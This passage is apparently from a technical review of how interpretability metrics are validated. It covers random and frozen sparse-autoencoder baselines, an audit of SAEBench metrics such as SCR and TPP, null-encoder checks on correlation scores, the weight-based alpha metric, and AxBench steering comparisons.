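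The test is weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because it may be close to impossible. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that sparse optimization can succeed when a layer's width is proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. With 20 active features out of 3,200, that factor is roughly ln(3,200 / 20), or about 5, which gives a width of around 100 times some constant. The artificial layer has a width of exactly 100. The rarest features may also be hard to learn because they occur only about once in 300,000 samples. TopK's 43% is a partial positive control because it shows that recovering that much was possible, but nobody knows how much a perfect method would have recovered.

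Korznikov and colleagues assumed that features occur independently, which is probably false of real networks, so they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With a target of 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs. Explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

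### Randomizing the SAE

For real activations, the team kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. This asks something different from the experiment on Pythia. An SAE on a random network has nothing learned to find, while an SAE with random parts still receives the activations of a model that has learned a great deal. The three baselines were:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each of them.
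- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, so each latent responds to a random mixture of activations. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and may move during training, as long as the cosine between each direction and its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

The team got the idea for the soft-frozen decoder from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions were still close to where they had started. The team suspected that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to a random dictionary.

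The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, with 73,728 latents per SAE. The paper's main claim is that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Some baseline latents have quite abstract descriptions, such as words expressing kindness, or expressions of time that point to future events and deadlines.

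The scores for each variant, for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, show a less uniform picture:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline scores come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder produced those for auto-interpretability and causal editing, and the fully frozen decoder produced the one for sparse probing. When the random directions can't move, explained variance drops from 0.85 to 0.57, or to 0.58 for the JumpReLU design. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, a much worse result than the soft-frozen decoder's.

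### How random are the baselines?

Shi and colleagues take the result to mean that a high score can arise with directions that "barely move from their random initialization". That is a generous description of the soft-frozen decoder. A direction d with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction perpendicular to r that training is free to choose. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.64 and 0.36, so up to 36% of each direction can be learned.

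Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that even one of the 73,728 soft-frozen latents can reach a cosine of 1 with a given feature. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature, about 30 times the typical cosine of 0.02 between two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is unrestricted and can learn to activate the latent exactly when the feature is present.

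The team also tried tighter limits on the directions. The last row below is for a decoder that starts with the same kind of directions but keeps them fixed.

| Lowest cosine allowed | Share that can be learned | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

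In the first three rows, the downstream scores hardly change as the limit tightens, which Korznikov and colleagues take as a sign that the metrics are insensitive to learning. The last row suggests that the causal editing score does depend on learning, and that a little learning raises it considerably. Cutting the learned share from 36% to 10% lowers the score by 0.05, and removing the remaining 10% lowers it by another 0.12. The sparse probing score, however, is as high with no learning in the decoder as with 36%.

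Even the SAE with a fully frozen decoder isn't completely random, because its encoder has about 170 million trained weights. For the main results, the team also drew the decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they favour the directions in which those activations vary most. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43. By the strict definition, this SAE is a degenerate solution if the target property is that it has learned its decoder directions, but not if the target property is that its latents become active at the right moments.

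### Scores next to doing nothing

Comparing scores with their null values also changes how closely the frozen decoder appears to match the fully trained SAE. On sparse probing, the trained SAE is 0.22 above guessing and the frozen decoder 0.19, so most of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing doesn't depend on learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by accident. On causal editing, where an edit with no effect should score 0.5, the trained SAE is 0.22 above that score and the frozen decoder only 0.05, so most of the trained SAE's advantage on this task comes from learned directions.

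An SAE that seems to have collapsed supports the figure of 0.5. It had a frozen decoder and came from a repeat of the experiments on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Its explained variance was 0.000, and it scored exactly 0.500 on sparse probing. On causal editing it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. At layer 19 of Gemma, every variant scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on causal editing. The baselines come very close to the trained SAEs at these two layers, but mainly because editing hardly works with any of them, so the metric can't separate good SAEs from bad ones there.

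Sparse probing separated trained SAEs from the baselines better at layer 19 than at layer 12. At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.81, the soft-frozen decoder 0.76 and the frozen decoder 0.73. With five latents per concept instead of one, the trained SAEs scored higher than the best baseline in every setting, for example 0.85 compared with 0.80 at layer 12.

The latest version of the paper includes significance tests across the three models and layers. Fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each variant had only three training runs, so some of the nonsignificant gaps may also be real. The tests do rule out a general tie between trained and frozen SAEs.

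### An editing test with a limit on the number of changes

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a frozen decoder as a control for their own metric. Their test uses GPT-2 Small and a task in which the model has to work out whether Anna or Tom gets the ball.

They first built a dictionary by hand. For example, the direction for "the answer is Anna" is the average activation over all prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. To change the answer to Maria, they subtract Anna's direction and add Maria's. After edits with this dictionary, the model's prediction matched its prediction after a full replacement of the activations more than 80% of the time. The dictionary serves as a positive control because it shows that removing one direction and adding another can produce such edits.

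For an SAE, an algorithm searches for a few latents to remove or add so that the activations come as close as possible to those from a prompt with the other name. The number of latents must be limited because, as the paper notes, editing is trivial if the activations are sums of many random directions and one may change a lot of them. The test doesn't require the latents to be interpretable.

Changing two to six latents in SAEs trained on prompts from this task could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name of the recipient. SAEs trained on the same prompts with frozen random directions did much worse. So this metric separates learned directions from random ones, which agrees with the low editing score of the fully frozen decoder on layer 12 of Gemma.

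SAEs trained on general web text, the usual practice, did no better than the frozen SAEs trained on the task. It often took changes to 32 or more of their latents to produce a measurable effect. The comparison isn't quite fair to the general SAEs, because the frozen ones had seen the right kind of prompt and Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly. Many latents in the general SAEs also had clear interpretations that fitted earlier findings about the model. An SAE can evidently be good for describing activations and still be a poor tool for changing them, so the two uses need separate scores.

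### From the method to the metric

Both critical papers changed their conclusions between versions. Heap and colleagues first suggested that SAEs provide "limited insights" into the structure that a model learns during training. The conference version, retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, states that the result doesn't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features, and that the problem is how SAEs are currently evaluated. Heap and colleagues also stress that their claim is about average scores.

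Korznikov and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", although they added that they weren't judging SAEs as a paradigm. In the latest version, they put more weight on the argument that standard metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They recommend that anyone who presents a new design train all three baselines on the same data, use several runs where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately instead of a single pass or fail.

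The later conclusions fit the experiments better. Because a random network can get a high auto-interpretability score, a high score doesn't show that features were learned. This result doesn't establish how much the SAE on the trained network found. The results on artificial data come closest to evidence against SAEs themselves, though the task may have been too hard. Simpler methods often beat SAEs on practical tasks, which is more direct evidence.

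## How is a metric checked with both broken and perfect solutions?

A metric that gives random solutions low scores may still be useless. It should also give high scores to solutions known to be right, higher scores to better solutions, and about the same score when researchers repeat the measurement with a new random seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checked the sparse autoencoder (SAE) metrics in SAEBench in all of these ways. Two of them failed several checks even though they gave SAEs with random weights scores near zero. The random baseline also needs checking, because it can be strong enough to hide real effects.

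### Why one random baseline is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Physicists often simplify a complicated system by tracking a few quantities, and they commonly test whether the current values of those quantities predict their future values. A "simplification" that replaces every state of the system with the number 0 predicts its future perfectly, because its value is always 0. It passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but on all 129 it failed a further test of whether the simplified version preserves chosen measurements of the original system.

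For positive controls, the paper used 24 artificial systems whose correct simplifications were known. Together, the two tests accepted all 24 correct simplifications and rejected all 72 empty ones, while the self-prediction test alone accepted 47 of the 72. When a program estimated the simplifications from data, the two tests accepted 17 of 24.

A metric can also reject every degenerate solution and still support too strong a conclusion. The same paper labels each SAE latent with the token that most disproportionately follows its activation. A latent passes if that token is more than four times as common after the latent activates as it is elsewhere. None of the 16 degenerate latents passed. But when the researchers removed the contribution of each strongly labelled latent, the model got specifically worse at predicting the latent's token in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control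 latents with similar activity. The labels carry information, but a high score on the labelling test doesn't show that the model uses the latent to predict that token. The removal test may miss some effects, so 45% isn't the share of correct labels.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on both valid and broken explanations in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, then changed either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. Metrics that compare outputs, or the information in the two models, did not reliably distinguish valid explanations from broken ones. Only metrics that intervene on the system did, and only if the interventions included the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score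 in causal tests of neural networks, checks only the output, so an explanation with a perfect score can still be wrong about the intermediate steps. The team's new metric passed every test, though the team also built the benchmark.

### What SCR and TPP measure

The two metrics that did badly in Chanin's audit both remove latents and watch what happens to a probe.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a biased dataset, for example one in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. A probe trained to tell professors from nurses can then rely on gender. Researchers find the N latents whose average activation differs most between texts about men and texts about women, and set them to zero. They test the probe, without retraining it, on data where gender and profession are unrelated:

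SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a fair probe − accuracy before)

The fair probe is one trained on unbiased data. If the biased probe gets 60%, the fair probe 90%, and the biased probe 75% after the removal, SCR is 15 / 30 = 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. Researchers find the N latents whose removal most damages one of these probes, say the one for nurses, and set those latents to zero. TPP is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, TPP is 0.15.

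Both scores should be high if an SAE represents each concept with a few latents of its own. N is usually 10, but SAEBench reports results for values from 2 to 500.

### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin first measured noise by evaluating a single SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google trained on its Gemma models. Because the SAE was the same each time, any difference between the scores came from the metric.

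If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs with one run each have to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is significant at the 95% level. The factor 2.78 would be 1.96 if s were known exactly, and is larger because s comes from only five runs.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
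| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes metric is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. For TPP with 50 latents, a difference must be almost as large as the score itself to be reliable. Even ordinary sparse probing is noisy enough that the 0.03 gap Korznikov and colleagues found between a fully trained SAE and one with frozen random directions would not be reliable if each SAE had been run only once.

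The auto-interpretability score looks stable here partly because it averages over 1,000 latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines the scores of individual latents. In one version of the test, repeating the random draw of examples gave rankings of latents that were less consistent than chance. In another, using different language models to write the descriptions would give similar averages but different results for which latents are the most interpretable. A reliable average therefore doesn't justify picking the best latents by their scores.

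### Two broken SAEs

Chanin then broke a smaller Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version has random weights and a threshold chosen to keep about as many latents active at a time as in the original, roughly 125. The other keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder's directions among the latents. Its latents still activate at the right moments, but each adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction.

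The table shows averages over three runs, with N = 10 for TPP and SCR and five latents for both kinds of probing.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.046 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

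Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the scores for either kind of probing or for auto-interpretability, because these metrics use only the latents' activations. Someone who reported only these metrics could present an SAE with a shuffled decoder as a success. The SAE with random weights also scores 0.744 on sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, so it achieves about two thirds of the original SAE's improvement over guessing.

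Causal editing and SCR each catch both broken SAEs. The broken SAEs' causal editing scores are even below the 0.5 that an edit with no effect should get, probably because adding the wrong directions also changes attributes that an edit should leave alone. Chanin also counts TPP as a pass, which is generous because the original's TPP score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs, so it is not clearly above 0.004.

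If these broken SAEs were the only test, SCR would look like a better metric than sae-probes.

### A perfect SAE

A language model's true features are unknown, so nobody can build a perfect SAE for one. Chanin instead used SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose activations are sums of 16,384 known directions. The audit included 35 trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, enough for a quarter of the features. To measure an SAE's true quality, Chanin paired each latent with a different true direction and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The perfect SAE, or *oracle*, has the 4,096 most common true directions, and each of its latents is active only when its feature is present, and with the same strength.

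With the usual N of 10, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The oracle's limited size can't explain this, because all the SCR tasks used features it contains.

The next table shows how well each metric's ranking of the trained SAEs agreed with their true quality, as a rank correlation.

| Metric | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

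At N = 10, SCR tracks quality among the trained SAEs, even though it ranks the oracle wrongly. At N = 500, better SAEs tend to get worse SCR scores. TPP has the opposite problem to SCR at N = 10, and its scores don't track quality at its usual setting. SCR's results at N = 10 also varied with the data. Across three variants of the dataset, its correlation with quality among the trained SAEs ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five of them.

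Sparse probing did better. With 16 latents, its correlations ranged from +0.49 to +0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs had room for. But when the task was to detect a single such feature, a perfect SAE could hardly stand out, because almost every trained SAE got more than 99% right, even though their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin couldn't check auto-interpretability or causal editing this way, because the artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe or edit. The evidence that these two metrics track quality is therefore weaker.

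### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should generally improve as it trains, so a good metric should rise. Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing and auto-interpretability all improved, but TPP and SCR, measured with 500 latents removed, fell.

The TPP score rose during training for all four SAEs when N was 10 or less, and fell for all four when N was 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at N = 10, so a researcher using the standard setting could conclude that training was making an SAE worse.

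According to Chanin, a falling score implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. This is an extrapolation, because the slopes cover only the period after the first 100 million tokens. When Chanin did test random weights, at N = 10, they scored close to zero on both metrics. The decline is a problem even without the extrapolation, because researchers use these metrics to detect differences like the small improvements that occur late in training.

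The sae-probes metric held up best. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the metric's random variation from one snapshot to the next. The result was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for causal editing and 1.8 for auto-interpretability. Chanin attributes the sae-probes result to averaging over 113 datasets, which evens out the quirks of any one of them, and to using cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalize large weights in the probe.

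Reconstruction error did better still, at 14.2, but Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test showed that an SAE can reconstruct well without recovering the true features.

Those four SAEs were deliberately very different. Chanin also compared four variants of one design, training each from three random seeds. This is closer to the comparisons researchers make when choosing settings. Of 34 scores, only seven clearly separated the variants: four reconstruction scores, sae-probes with one latent and with five, and causal editing. Nine scores, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, ranked a different variant first for each seed. A metric that ranked the four variants at random would do that 38% of the time, so the count proves little by itself, but it shows that a comparison based on one seed can be unreliable.

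Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. Since sae-probes can't detect a scrambled decoder, it makes sense to report it with a metric that can, such as reconstruction error or causal editing. Three months after the audit, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still said that a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

### How high can pure noise score?

A random baseline doesn't always score close to zero. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) studies metrics for encoders, which turn data into a list of numbers called codes. Researchers test encoders on artificial data with known factors, such as an object's position and colour, to see whether the codes recover them. The most common metric, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), pairs each factor with a different code so that the correlations are as strong as possible, then averages their absolute values.

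The team's *null encoder* outputs random numbers that have nothing to do with the data. Over n samples, the correlation between one such code and one factor is usually within about 1/√n of zero. But the pairing picks the best of m codes, and the largest of many accidental correlations can be sizeable:

null score ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

Some language models with 8 billion parameters have 4,096 activations at one point, so m = 4,096. With 200 samples, the formula gives a null score of √(2 × 8.32 / 200), or about 0.29. With 20,000 samples, the null score falls to about 0.03.

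A null encoder can score much higher than the formula predicts. In one of the team's comparisons, with half as many codes as samples, the formula gave 0.48, but the null encoder scored about 0.83. Joshi and colleagues explain that accidental correlations are larger in very small samples than the formula assumes. Running a null encoder is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

Their checklist for researchers includes these steps:

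- Compare the number of codes with the number of samples, and distrust MCC if m is more than a tenth of n.
- Run every metric on a random or constant encoder with the same numbers of codes, samples and factors, and report the result.
- Find out whether the factors are correlated. If they are, prefer R², described below.
- If there are more codes than factors, use several metrics and compare with encoders that have equal numbers of both.

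The one-tenth rule doesn't follow from the formula. Ten codes with 20 samples have the same ratio as 4,096 codes with 8,192 samples, but the formula gives 0.48 for the first case and 0.05 for the second. The team's experiments used at most 200 codes, so the rule may be too strict for large models.

A broken encoder need not be random, and testing MCC with only a null encoder would miss two problems. First, MCC can be high when the codes mix the factors together. Suppose there are two factors, A and B, and both codes output A + B. No one could separate A from B using these codes, yet each code's correlation with each factor is √((1 + ρ) / 2), where ρ is the correlation between A and B. That is 0.71 if the factors are unrelated and 0.97, close to a perfect score, if ρ is 0.9. Second, MCC gives 1.0 to an encoder that perfectly recovers one factor out of ten and drops the rest, because it scores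 only the pairs it can form.

R² was the most robust metric against noise. It measures how well a regression on the codes predicts the factors in unseen samples. Accidental correlations don't carry over to new samples, so the null encoder scores about zero no matter how many codes it has. But R² also gives a perfect score to codes that mix all the factors, as long as the mixing can be undone, so it can show that the codes contain information about the factors but not that each code stands for one factor.

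### When the random baseline is too strong

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a baseline that random directions make too hard to beat. The project studied whether directions inside language models, such as the one associated with refusing a request, lie in a subspace spanned by three directions for moral concepts. It measured each direction's *projection* onto the subspace, which is 1 if the direction lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

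For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson projected random directions onto the same subspace, drawing them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so directions drawn evenly from the whole space would be an unrealistic baseline. A direction counted as evidence of a link only if it projected more strongly than 95% of these *covariance-matched* directions.

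That threshold was 0.26 on the OLMo-3 model, 0.36 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen, so a projection of 0.6 would be far above it on OLMo but far below it on Qwen.

A few huge activations cause this. A single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen's activations and 32% in Llama's, while the largest in OLMo accounts for 1.4%. Suppose, as an exaggerated example, that one of 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. A random direction drawn with these standard deviations typically has a component of about 100 in the large dimension and a combined length of about 10 in the others, so it points almost exactly along the large one. If the moral subspace happens to contain most of that dimension, nearly every random direction projects strongly onto the subspace. A real moral direction would then stand out only if it lay almost entirely inside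 the subspace, and a weaker but real link would look like no link.

A positive control can reveal this kind of failure. At the token where OLMo decides whether to refuse, moral directions left out when building the subspace had projections between 0.40 and 0.47, below the random threshold of about 0.56. Since the test couldn't detect directions known to be moral, a low result for the refusal direction would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

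The activations at this token vary in few directions, equivalent to about 14.7 equally important ones, and no single dimension dominates. Three dimensions are a large share of 14.7, so a typical random direction should have a projection of about √(3 / 14.7), or 0.45, which is as high as the projections of the moral directions.

Reblitz-Richardson's main repair for the huge activations is to rescale every dimension to the same spread before drawing the random directions. The verdict for OLMo, which didn't have the problem, is the same before and after rescaling, as it should be. But in one test of the refusal direction, the two repairs led to opposite conclusions. Rescaling gave a projection of 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the controls, while removing the largest dimensions gave 0.21, compared with 0.45 to 0.55. When the repairs disagree, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at a different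 token or with a different prompt format, because no repair of the baseline can settle the question. These results come from one research project, and only Qwen and Llama had the problem with huge activations.

### Testing a metric that uses only the weights

Some metrics for neural networks use no data. The best known, *alpha*, is calculated from the weights of one layer. It describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare in the product of the layer's weight matrix and its transpose. Its proponents say that well-trained layers have an alpha between 2 and 6, and other researchers have used it to decide which layers to shrink and to set each layer's learning rate.

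Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested the alpha metric by replacing the weights of one layer at a time, either with the random weights the layer had before training or with new random ones. In 100 small networks trained to read handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 97%, every layer had an average alpha between 3.8 and 4.8.

Restoring the original random weights of the third, fourth or fifth of the six layers reduced accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Drawing new weights for any layer reduced it to about 10%, the level of guessing. Yet alpha had a similar distribution in both cases, mostly well above 6, so it couldn't be used to distinguish working networks from broken ones.

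The team also drew new weights for single layers of larger networks. Many layers of ViT, an image classifier, then had an alpha far outside the good range while the network stayed accurate. In ResNet34, another image classifier, many layers had a good alpha while the network was little more accurate than chance. The rank correlation between alpha and accuracy was 0.006 for ResNet34, −0.036 for ViT, −0.038 for the language model GPT-2 and −0.134 for its larger version.

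Alpha is defensible as a rough sign of whether a layer has been trained, since only a small share of 10,000 untrained layers fell in the good range. A layer with random weights is untrained, so on this reading a value above 6 is correct even if the network can do without that layer. This defense doesn't help anyone who wants to use alpha to predict how well the whole model works.

The team also trained networks while holding alpha fixed. Accuracy was roughly 90% whether alpha was between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. Networks therefore don't need a good alpha to learn, although holding it fixed reduced accuracy somewhat in every case. Very low values may still be a warning sign, because networks that started training with an average alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn the task.

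## What does it show when a trivial method matches an elaborate one?

The meaning of a tie depends on whether the trivial method has the property the metric is meant to measure. If it does, the metric may be sound, and the tie suggests that the elaborate method adds nothing on that task, so researchers should reconsider that method. If the trivial method can't have the property, it is a degenerate solution, and its high score counts against the metric, which researchers should repair or replace.

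In two large comparisons from 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simpler methods. These results mostly fit the first diagnosis. Two popular tests of truthfulness fit the second, because rules that use no factual knowledge score well on them.

### Steering with a plain instruction

*Steering* a language model means pushing its answers towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. With an SAE, researchers do this by strengthening one latent while the model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with several alternatives on two of Google's Gemma-2 models. They tested two layers of each model with 500 concepts per layer, which they took from published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept they also prepared 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The alternatives included:

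- **Prompting.** A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the user's request.
- **LoRA.** This common form of finetuning trains a small set of extra weights on the examples that contain the concept.
- **DiffMean.** The researchers subtract the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and add a multiple of the result to the model's activations.

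The steered models then answered ordinary requests, and another language model judged the answers. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which later reran the test, gives some examples. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. It got 2 points for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China described Beijing and got 0 because it had ignored the request. An unsteered model would also get 0 on most requests, because it wouldn't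 mention the concept. The metric therefore gives low scores to two obvious degenerate solutions, leaving the model unsteered and making it talk only about the concept.

Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each method detects a concept in a text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
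|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting does steer the model, which writes fluent, relevant answers that include the concept, so the first diagnosis applies. Anyone who only wants such answers has no reason to use an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because the developers trained these models to follow instructions. That explains why prompting wins, but it doesn't give users a reason to choose another method. The objection matters more to researchers who want to understand the model, since they learn little from a prompt about what happens inside it. But DiffMean also works on the activations, and it significantly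 outperformed the SAEs too. It won 58.7% of the direct comparisons with them, while prompting won 94.5%.

The result may also reflect flaws in the descriptions as much as in the SAEs. If a latent stands for horses but is described as "farms", steering with it produces text about horses, and the judge gives no credit for farms. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic descriptions tend to cover single tokens rather than abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores. Choosing latents with the training examples instead of the descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

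The word counts in the last row show how the diagnosis can change with the target property. This method, usually called a *bag of words*, trains a classifier on how often each word occurs in a passage, without using the network. If the goal is to find passages about a concept, it works, and the SAE adds almost nothing. But word counts can't capture how the network represents the concept, so if the goal is to show that a latent does, their 0.914 is a null score, which the best-chosen latents barely exceed.

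The 0.914 also has a less favorable explanation. Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit statistical quirks of text written by language models. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contain the concept, while Gemma wrote many of those that don't, so the classifier may partly be distinguishing one model's text from the other's. If so, it would do worse on ordinary text, and even the first reading would be too favorable.

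### Choosing latents that can steer

The first reply to AxBench kept its concepts but used different latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish between latents that respond to a concept in the input and latents that make the model write about it. One latent responds to words like "primary". When they strengthened it a great deal, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". When they strengthened another latent, for "hair", by the right amount, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

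To find latents of the second kind, they calculate an *output score*:

1. List the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most strongly.
2. Start the model on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and strengthen the latent.
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next token, and multiply its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for a high rank and close to 0 for a low one.

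They then dropped latents with an output score below 0.1. On the larger Gemma model, the remaining latents had an average steering score of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so this looks like a roughly threefold improvement.

Much of the gain didn't come from the filter. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test without filtering, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. They suggest that they may have drawn different requests, or that scores from a language-model judge are unstable. Relative to these unfiltered scores, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the latents that passed, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts, so the higher average doesn't help a user who wants a concept whose latent fails the filter. Prompting scored about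 1.07 on both layers, still around twice as high as the filtered latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the descriptions. As labels, they used the tags, such as "baseball", that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They counted a latent as detecting a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts it detected. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

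With these labels, SAE steering on the larger Gemma model came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and matched it on several forums, though prompting remained better. As a control, they also steered with 100 random latents under their original descriptions and got scores about as low as those in AxBench. The improvement therefore came from the choice of latents and labels rather than from some other change to the test. Both seem to matter, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even under the original descriptions.

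The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where LoRA had to handle the original concepts. Prompting scored higher when they reran it with the new labels, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work with than many automatic descriptions, and LoRA might have improved too. They present their tuning of the steering strength for each latent as another difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing the strength separately for every concept.

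The judge made mistakes in these tests. It gave 0 points for the concept to a model that was steered with the latent for "training" and drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. Such errors make the SAEs look worse than they are, although a small trial with students found no clear sign that the judge favours particular methods. The approach is also limited, since Jørgensen and Hansen didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

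The two replies show that some SAE latents can steer a model, and that researchers can find them with better labels and a causal test. The practical conclusion doesn't change, because prompting still works better and the new labels require the kind of labelled data that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, less useful in products than in research, where it can help confirm that a latent's label is right.

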